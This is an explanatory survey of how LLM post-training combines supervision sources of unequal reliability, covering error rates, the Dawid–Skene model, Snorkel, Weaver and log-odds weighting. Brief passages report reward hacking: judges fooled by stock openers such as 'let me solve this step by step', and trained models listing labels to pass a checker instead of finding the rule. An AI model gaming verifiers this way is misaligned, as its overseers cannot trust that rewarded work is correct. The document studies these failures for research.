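# Combining supervision sources of unequal trustworthiness in language model post-training

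## What are the sources of supervision, and how do their errors differ?

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, write working code and refuse requests it should refuse. Unlike pretraining, post-training depends on judgments about what a good output is. For example, a person writes an example answer or picks the better of two responses, or a program marks a solution right or wrong. A supervision source is any person, program or other model that supplies such a label, preference or score.

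Developers mix many supervision sources because no single source is cheap, dependable and able to assess every task. These sources err at different rates, in different directions and for different reasons, and some of their errors repeat whenever the same kind of response comes up. The mixture would be fairly easy to handle if the sources differed only in how often they err.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

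*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response to write. People often find it much easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to write an ideal one.

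Preference learning takes advantage of that. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any response $y$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$, so that preferred responses score higher. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other,

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

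When two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to choose either, and when one leads by 2 points, they choose it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy (the language model being trained) towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy trained without this penalty would learn to produce responses that score well but aren't good.

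Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability under the starting model, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

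where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So a policy already implies a set of scores. Put those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and $c(x)$ cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

When a policy is trained directly on preference pairs, the loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. An annotator's mistake therefore affects the policy without first passing through a separately trained reward model that could be audited.

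For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a response. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm for this setting. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives each response an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

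Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if only the first of four responses to a maths problem is correct, an accurate verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

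If the verifier rejects the correct response because of its formatting, all four rewards are 0, every advantage is 0 (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from its one success. If the verifier instead accepts the correct response but also accepts the second, which is wrong, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

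### What each source observes

No source of supervision observes quality directly. Experts come closest because they can follow a proof line by line or notice that a drug dose is wrong, but their time is scarce and they make mistakes too. A crowd worker typically compares two texts using some guidelines and limited time, and reports a choice without a reason. Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice. A reward model fitted to such labels may reward length or caution unless other pairs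 in the data separate those qualities from accuracy.

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes its format, and compares it with a reference answer using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. It does not check the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning passes.

Unit tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on a finite set of inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, in which the task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The program passed because the elements happened to come out sorted on the benchmark's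 own inputs. An added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1 exposed the bug.

A judge is a language model that assesses responses. It reads the whole response and can recognise when two differently worded answers agree, but nothing guarantees that its verdict matches the facts, especially when it has no reference answer to compare with. Developers sometimes ask a judge only to look for an error, because they expect finding one flaw to be easier than certifying a whole solution. Failure to find an error is weak evidence that the solution is correct.

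A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, which a judge or program checks one at a time. The verdict on a criterion may be wrong, but the list may also leave out something that matters. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

### Error rates and Youden's J

To measure a source, auditors compare its verdicts with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct (which may contain errors of their own). Each response then falls into one cell of a confusion matrix:

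| | Response is good | Response is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Source accepts | True positive | False positive |
| Source rejects | False negative | True negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the source accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

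A perfect source has J = 1. A source that accepts 70% of everything, good or bad, has a false-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, so J = 0, as it should be when verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, the source is worse than useless unless someone notices and flips its verdicts.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a bad response earns the false-positive rate on average, and a good response earns one minus the false-negative rate. J is the difference between these two averages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the learning signal comes from this difference. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, works out when verifier errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. J does not show which kind of error a verifier makes. A verifier that rejects 30% of good responses and accepts no bad ones has the same J as one that accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects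 no good ones.

Published audits often report the share of *accepted* responses that are wrong, which is easy to mistake for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that are accepted. Unlike the false-positive rate, the share of accepted responses that are wrong also depends on how many wrong responses the policy produces. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, report both measures for the public tests that come with programming problems. On the TACO benchmark, with programs from the model Qwen3-4B, the tests accepted 12.1% of wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. On CodeContests the two figures were 8.7% and 20.7%. The tests were only slightly worse on TACO, but the policy was much less accurate there. The figures imply that about 6% of its TACO programs were correct, against 25% on CodeContests.

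### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Two sources with the same error rate can make very different kinds of errors. Errors are random when their probability depends only on whether the response is good. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it has the same 10% chance of rejecting any correct answer. Errors are systematic when their probability also depends on other features of the prompt or response, such as format or length.

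Deployed checkers produce plenty of systematic errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers to maths problems and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, so that any rejection had to be the checker's mistake. Four widely used checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one library in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a trailing full stop or line break did most of the damage. (These are rates on constructed variants. Real models don't add stray full stops at the same frequency.)

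Xin also found that one checker's false positives depend on the size of the reference answer. The checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it rejects every answer that is off by one when the reference answer is below 10,000 and accepts every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Its average false-positive rate of 16% on these off-by-one answers therefore combines a rate of 0% for smaller reference answers with a rate of 100% for larger ones.

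Unit test errors are also concentrated in certain tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, by sampling 16 programs per task from an untrained policy. For 143 of the 216 tasks with enough data to analyse, no accepted program failed the much larger extended test suite. The errors were in the remaining third. If the original tests accept a wrong program, they accept it every time the policy writes it, so these errors don't average out over many samples as random errors would.

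Some systematic false positives are also exploitable, meaning the policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi collect several examples from attacks on judges. In one study, single symbols and stock openers like "let me solve this step by step" raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but larger judges in that study were not reliably safer.

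Error rates and J assume there is a fact for the source to get wrong, but often there isn't one. Liu, Shi and Sun call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and the three words describe different things. An annotator who misreads a response makes an error that a second look would fix. Two annotators who both read carefully may still disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one, because they value different things. A third annotator's vote then settles what the majority prefers, but doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. A single Bradley–Terry reward model does not separate the two cases, because a 70/30 split gives the same fitted score gap whether the 30% were careless or wanted something else. Applying error rates or J to annotators who wanted something else treats a minority's values as a defect.

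### What the audits measured

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as reference labels, which agreed closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples. Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected 5 to 22% of the correct answers, and 42 to 65% on a broader set of science questions. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that about 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The most common cause was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval written as an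 inequality. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so by itself it gives little information about the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected.

Test suites make the opposite error: they accept wrong programs. When Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests eightyfold, the share of problems that models appeared to solve fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model got. Zhang found that 15.3% of the MBPP programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, but this figure overstates how many were wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from one model that were rewarded during training but failed the extended suite, and only about half contained wrong code. In many other cases, the extended tests were wrong or used inputs that the task didn't require programs to handle.

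Judges tend to accept answers they should reject. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares checkers and a judge on individual answers. A strict checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" only because the response had boxed it, while OpenAI's o3, as the judge, gave credit to a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

The table lists the audits that report actual error rates. The tasks and policies differ from row to row, so the direction of the errors is safer to compare than their size.

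| Source and task | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted | J | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, maths | 5–22% | Not reported; about 1% or less of accepted answers were wrong | – | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi, from Cai and colleagues |
| Public unit tests, three code benchmarks | 0%, by construction | 9–18% | 0.83–0.91 | Xu, He and colleagues |
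| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi, from Cai and colleagues |
| Language model searching its own answers for errors, olympiad problems | Under 1% | 88–91% | About 0.1 | Xu, He and colleagues |
| Weak judge with a rubric, medicine | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 | Gupta and Joshi, from Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Weak judge with a rubric, science | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 | Gupta and Joshi, from Mahmoud and colleagues |
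| AceMath-7B reward model, maths | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | Gupta and Joshi, from El Mansouri and colleagues |

The public tests reject no correct program "by construction" because a correct program must pass them by definition, along with the hidden tests that set the reference labels. The row on self-checking is the odd one. When the model did report an error in its own answer, it was right about 96 to 97% of the time, which sounds like a good verifier. It simply reported errors so rarely that nine in ten wrong answers got through. (The false-negative rate and J in that row follow from the published figures by arithmetic.)

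Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while tests and judges tend to accept wrong ones, but there are exceptions. The AceMath reward model is stricter than any rule-based checker in the table's maths rows. Gupta and Joshi list further exceptions. In one audit of software-repair tasks, tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct fix. A rule-based checker can also be far too lenient when it checks a stand-in for the real goal. On a benchmark of inductive logic, models were supposed to discover a general rule, but the checker looked only at whether the predicted labels matched. Trained models listed the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

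Programs written by a language model can be reliable verifiers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check whether a proposed counterexample really refutes a mathematical statement. An author with graduate training independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs and traced no error to a faulty program. That result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%, but this is far below the 61.9% cited earlier. The most likely reason is that the conditions on a counterexample are explicit, whereas a test for a software fix has to capture what the maintainers wanted.

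So the better guide is Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. A source that accepts only one form of a correct answer will reject the others. One that checks only a few necessary conditions will accept any answer that meets them, including wrong ones.

Combining the two MATH-500 verifiers in the table, the rule-based checker (J = 0.90) and the language model (J = 0.50), raises three questions. First, how reliable is each source on the prompts that matter, where there may be no answer key to measure it against? Second, given those reliabilities, how much weight should each source get, and should the language model's verdict count at all when the checker has already accepted an answer? Third, do those weights stay right throughout training? Weights that are right at the first step can be badly wrong by the last, because the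 policy keeps changing and a verifier's reliability can depend on which model generated the responses. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers missed more correct answers as the models producing them got stronger. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak generator and 17% of those from a strong one.

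## How can reliability be estimated when the right answers are unknown?

An audit needs reference labels, and most post-training prompts don't have any. But when several sources assess the same responses, their accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, a method statisticians have used since the 1970s. Suppose two judges make accept-or-reject decisions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of decisions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two judges that guess will agree on only 50%.

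Suppose judges A, B and C each accept or reject the same 1,000 responses, and nobody knows which responses are good. All three agree on 510. C disagrees with the other two on 230, B on 150 and A on 110. An obvious way to estimate each judge's accuracy is to treat the majority verdict as correct, which gives A 89%, B 85% and C 77%.

These grades overstate the accuracy of the two weaker judges. The counts are what judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce on average, if half the responses are good and each judge has the same error rate on good and bad ones. The grades differ from these accuracies because the majority is wrong about 10% of the time and each judge's own vote helps decide the majority it is graded against.

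### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. In their model, each item $i$ has a hidden true label $y_i$, and a share $\pi_k$ of items has the true label $k$. Each source $m$ has its own confusion matrix, whose entry $\theta_m^{jk}$ is the probability that the source reports $j$ when the truth is $k$. For a source that only accepts or rejects, the false-positive and false-negative rates determine the whole matrix.

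Dawid and Skene also assume conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one source's report gives no information about another's. The probability of seeing the labels $z_{i1},\dots,z_{iM}$ on an item is then

$$P(z_{i1},\dots,z_{iM}) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m^{z_{im}k}$$

If the confusion matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in the confusion matrices by counting. Neither is known, so the expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out both steps for language models acting as annotators. The E-step holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes how probable each true label is:

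$$p(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m^{z_{im}k}$$

The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the sources, counting each item fractionally:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i=k), \qquad \theta_m^{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} p(y_i = k)}{\sum_i p(y_i = k)}$$

With the three judges, a natural starting point is the majority verdict, which gives the first estimates of 89%, 85% and 77%. Now take the 110 responses on which A disagrees with B and C. Under these estimates, the odds that A is right are

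$$\frac{0.89}{0.11}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\frac{0.23}{0.77} \approx 0.43$$

or a probability of about 30%. So the next M-step credits A with 30% of those 110 responses, where the majority vote credited it with none. After the same treatment of the other disagreements, the estimates become 88%, 82% and 72%, and later rounds close in on 90%, 80% and 70%. At those values, A's lone verdict is almost exactly as likely to be right as the joint verdict of B and C (49% against 51%).

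Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". It is sure in that no round makes the observed labels less probable under the model, though a bad starting point can still lead to a poor solution. Nobody knew at the time whether the labels alone determine the right answer. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), proofs came much later. Some covered a simpler version in which each source is equally accurate on every class, and others used tensor decompositions to cover the general model.

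Using one confusion matrix per source also assumes that a source's error rates are the same on easy and hard items. An extension called GLAD gives each source an ability $\alpha_m$ and each item an easiness $\beta_i$, and sets the chance of a correct label to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$. When an item's easiness is zero, every source has a 50% chance of labeling it correctly. GLAD is more realistic, but as of 2021 it was unclear whether labels alone are enough to determine the parameters of such richer models.

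### Solving for accuracy from pairwise agreement

For the three judges there is a shortcut that needs no iteration. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, build a labelling system called FlyingSquid on it. Write $v_i=+1$ when judge $i$ accepts and $-1$ when it rejects, and $y=+1$ or $-1$ for a response that is really good or bad. The product $v_i y$ is then $+1$ whenever the judge is right, and its average is $a_i = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$. Nobody can observe $a_i$, because nobody can observe $y$. But $y^2=1$, so $v_iv_j = (v_iy)(v_jy)$, and if the two judges' errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

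$$a_i a_j = \mathbb{E}[v_iv_j] = 2\times\text{agreement}-1$$

The right-hand side can be computed from the verdicts alone. In the example, A and B agree on 74% of responses (the 510 unanimous ones plus the 230 where only C disagrees), A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

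Multiply the two values that involve A and divide by the third. B and C cancel, which leaves $a_A^2$:

$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8, \qquad a_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.24}{0.32}} = 0.6, \qquad a_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.24}{0.48}} = 0.4$$

Converting back with $(1+a)/2$ gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

A square root can also be negative, so the values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit the table equally well. They correspond to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Two judges with accuracies of 10% and 20% are both right on 2% of responses and both wrong on 72%, so they also agree on 74%. More data can't show which solution is correct. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that the full model has the same ambiguity when there are two classes, because swapping the class names and adjusting every source's error rates to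 match gives identical predicted labels.

Telling the correct solution from the one with the labels flipped therefore requires an assumption from outside the data. Hanada and Futami designate one annotator and assume that it labels truly positive items "positive" more often than truly negative ones. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) describes several earlier papers that assume the average worker is right more than half the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid–Skene model to panels of language-model judges and keeps whichever solution agrees better with the majority vote.

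A common version of this assumption is that most sources beat chance. If C were right only 30% of the time, it would agree with A on 34% of responses and with B on 38%, while A and B would still agree on 74%. These rates show that C usually disagrees with the other two, but they could equally arise if C were the one good judge and A and B were both worse than chance. Only the assumption that most judges beat chance identifies C as the faulty one. If most of the judges are in fact worse than chance on some kind of prompt, the method rates the bad judges as good and the good one as bad, and its output doesn't reveal the error.

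### What the labels can and cannot determine

The example assumed balanced classes and symmetric errors. Without those assumptions the algebra is longer but has the same shape, and Youden's J takes the place of $a$. Let $p$ be the share of good responses. For two sources with independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts (how much more often both accept than they would if their verdicts were unrelated) is

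$$\text{Cov}_{ij} = p(1-p)\,J_i\,J_j$$

Three sources give three such covariances, which determine every J up to the common factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The three-way covariance, $p(1-p)(1-2p)J_iJ_jJ_k$, then determines $p$. Each source's false-positive and false-negative rates follow from $p$, its J and its acceptance rate. Jaffe and colleagues published this calculation in 2015, and *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to assess verifiers without any labels.

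At least three sources are needed because two supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three accept-or-reject sources can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. This matches the model's seven unknowns, which are $p$ and two error rates for each source. All three sources must also be informative, since a source with J = 0 has zero covariance with the other two and contributes nothing to the estimate.

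Hanada and Futami prove that two annotators can be enough to estimate reliability if they label two groups of items with different shares of positives, their error rates are the same in both groups, and each annotator is better than chance. In post-training, the groups might be easy and hard prompts, but verifiers often do worse on harder prompts, which violates the requirement of equal error rates.

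The covariance formula also implies that estimation is harder when few responses are good. $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when half the responses are good but about 0.05 when 5% are, which makes the signal in every covariance about a fifth as large. Good responses are often this rare on difficult prompts, where developers most want help from several verifiers.

Even with balanced classes, the estimates can be sensitive to small changes in agreement. Suppose that B and C agree on 60% of a sample of 1,000 responses instead of 62%, which is an ordinary fluctuation. A's estimated accuracy then rises from 90% to 94%. With 100 responses, agreement on 57% would also be ordinary, and A's estimated accuracy would be 102%. Fu and colleagues reduce the problem by solving many different triplets and taking the mean or median for each source. Hanada and Futami fit all the equations together and restrict the error rates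 to possible values. Neither method helps if the independence assumption fails, because the extra agreement from shared mistakes is counted as evidence of accuracy.

### Data programming and Snorkel

The Dawid–Skene model can be applied whether its sources are doctors or programs. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) used this to replace hand labelling with *labelling functions*, short programs that each vote on some of the data and abstain on the rest. Its example is a classifier that decides whether a sentence claims that a gene causes a disease. One function looks up the gene and disease in an existing database, which yields few but fairly accurate labels. A second applies a rule of thumb to the sentence and labels many more examples, but less accurately. A third combines the two approaches.

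In the simplest version, function $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ and is right with probability $\alpha_i$ when it votes. For a given true label, it votes correctly with probability $\beta_i\alpha_i$, votes wrongly with probability $\beta_i(1-\alpha_i)$, and abstains with probability $1-\beta_i$. Ratner and colleagues choose the values of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ that make the observed votes most probable, summing over both possible true labels, so they need no labelled examples. When the functions are independent, this is equivalent to a basic crowdsourcing model, although crowdsourcing usually involves many workers who each label a few items, while data programming uses a few functions that each label a large share of the items. Users can also declare that some functions are related, for example that one is meant to correct another.

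The fitted model then produces a probability for each label, and a second model trains on those probabilities. An example with a 90% chance of being positive contributes 0.9 times the loss for a positive label plus 0.1 times the loss for a negative one. Ratner and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of functions, error falls with the number of *unlabelled* examples at the same rate as it falls with labelled examples in ordinary training. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the true process fits the model, the votes carry all the information about the label that the example's features do, and the functions are between 80% and 90% accurate when they vote.

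In post-training, a source's abstentions can be evidence about the right answer. For example, a rule that rejects any program that fails to compile, and otherwise abstains, is useful and almost never wrong. It abstains on every good program but only on some bad ones, so an abstention is weak evidence that a program is good. The simple version leaves out this evidence because it gives abstention the same probability for both classes. FlyingSquid likewise encodes an abstention as a random vote, with both labels equally likely.

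Data programming raised F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by an average of 2.34 points over an earlier method that took its labels from databases, in tests on text about genomics, drug response and news. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a working system. In its user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labelling, and predictive performance was 45.5% higher on average. Across applications that included work with the US Food and Drug Administration, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. FlyingSquid later matched or beat the quality of such systems and estimated the accuracies of the label sources 170 times faster on average.

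### Weaver: weak supervision for verifiers

Developers who write labelling functions can inspect and rewrite bad rules, but those who download a reward model have to take it as it is and may not know whether it works on the task at hand. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, adapted weak supervision to this situation in a system called Weaver. They sampled 100 responses to each question from Llama 3.3 70B and scored every response with 33 open reward models and judges. The questions came from MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and two sets of exam questions, MMLU College and MMLU Pro.

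With enough labels, no special method would be necessary. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted weighted combinations with the full answer key, these beat a plain average of the scores by up to 11.2 points. When they fitted the weights on 1% of the data instead, accuracy fell by 20.1 points on average. Weaver uses its labelled set, also nominally 1% of the data, for the smaller task of estimating what share of responses is correct and choosing the cut-offs in the second step below.

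1. Weaver rescales every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, because some reward models produce unbounded numbers and judges say only yes or no.
2. It turns each score into an accept or reject verdict.
3. It discards verifiers that give nearly the same verdict to everything. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, for example, it drops any verifier whose acceptance rate lies outside that range.
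4. It estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates from pairwise statistics. For every pair of verifiers and every combination of verdicts, the model predicts a frequency. With all 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and gradient descent looks for the error rates that bring the predicted frequencies closest to the observed ones.
5. It applies Bayes' rule to the verdicts on each response, assuming independence, and returns the response most likely to be correct.

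The third step, dropping verifiers at both extremes, raised Weaver's average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison. Such verifiers add little but noise. Removing poor verifiers also makes it more likely that most of the remaining ones do better than chance.

Weaver's chosen responses were correct 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the first response alone, 72.2% for the most common answer among the 100 responses (majority voting), and 69.1% for the response with the highest average score from ten highly ranked reward models. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, because some questions had no correct response among the 100. It is not entirely clear how many labels Weaver used to reach 87.7%. In a separate test, it reached 84.5% when 1% of the data supplied the labels for estimating the share of correct responses, and 87.5% with 5%, after which more labels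 made no difference.

The gain of 18.6 points over plain averaging also depends on what goes into the average. Ten reward models from a general leaderboard are a weak opponent. Lee and colleagues took the same data and averaged *all* the verifiers, gave Weaver labels for 5% of the questions, and added some harder tests. They also included logistic regression fitted on the same 5%, and their own method, FUSE, which uses no labels and can estimate the verifiers' accuracy separately for each question. The table shows how often each method picked a correct response. (The first two rows are simple averages of the five benchmark results that Lee and colleagues report.)

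| Test | Random response | Average of all verifiers | Weaver | Logistic regression | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, 70B model | 63.1% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 81.9% |
| Five benchmarks, 8B model | 43.4% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| Questions from all five mixed, 70B model | 64.0% | 79.4% | 78.3% | – | 81.8% |
| Questions from all five mixed, 8B model | 40.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | – | 64.4% |
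| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Olympiad shortlist problems | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 63.8% |

Weaver's lead over a plain average shrinks to about four points on the separate benchmarks, and it falls behind on all the others. The mixed tests suggest that this is because a verifier can be good at mathematics and poor at chemistry, so a single pair of error rates for the whole pool describes neither. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had seen something similar when they used the answer key to group questions by difficulty and tuned the cut-offs for each group. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.8% with 8B models, but by only one point with 70B models.

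The nine verifiers were about equally good on the olympiad problems, so no weighting could help much. The result on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, is more worrying, because choosing by the average score did slightly worse than choosing at random. FUSE did better, but by only about two points. No method can gain much when the verifiers barely distinguish good responses from bad ones.

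Running dozens of large verifiers on every response takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single small model, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probabilities. It kept roughly 98% of the full system's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. For these results, it was trained on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested on the remaining 20%. With only 5% of GPQA Diamond to train on, it scored 42.6%, no better than taking the first response. The small model can therefore replace the full system for one known kind of question, but someone has to run all the verifiers on most of those questions first.

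Weaver selects among finished responses and does not train a policy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that its probabilities could serve as better labels for reinforcement learning, but leave that to future work. In their experiments, the model that wrote the responses had never received a reward from the 33 verifiers, so it had no chance to learn which incorrect responses they accept.

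## Once reliabilities are known, how much weight should each source get?

Weaver's final step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a response is correct from the sources' verdicts and error rates. This calculation also determines how much each verdict should count. When each source errs as often on good responses as on bad ones, the calculation reduces to a weighted vote.

### The log-odds rule

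Let $p$ be the share of good responses, and suppose source $m$ is right with probability $c_m$ whether the response is good or bad. Write $v_m=+1$ if the source accepts and $-1$ if it rejects. If the sources' errors are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by one factor per source:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid v)}{P(\text{bad}\mid v)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\prod_m \frac{P(v_m\mid\text{good})}{P(v_m\mid\text{bad})}$$

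Each factor is a likelihood ratio: how many times more often the source gives that verdict to good responses than to bad ones. An acceptance contributes $c_m/(1-c_m)$ and a rejection contributes the inverse. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid v)}{P(\text{bad}\mid v)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}+\sum_m v_m w_m, \qquad w_m=\log\frac{c_m}{1-c_m}$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and a crowd worker who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If the expert accepts a response and two such workers reject it, the expert's weight exceeds their combined weight, 2.20 to 1.69, and with even prior odds the response has a 62% chance of being good. A third worker's rejection raises their combined weight to 2.54 and lowers the chance to 41%. Using accuracies as weights would get the first case wrong, because the two workers' total of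 1.4 would exceed the expert's 0.9. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its rejection counts in the response's favour.

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush proved that this rule is the best possible. They restate the conditions in *The significance of independent decisions*: the voters' abilities are known, they vote independently, they want the same thing, and the two alternatives are symmetric, meaning that neither starts out more likely and both mistakes are equally bad. If 80% of responses are good, the alternatives are not symmetric, and the prior term adds 1.39 to the total before anyone votes.

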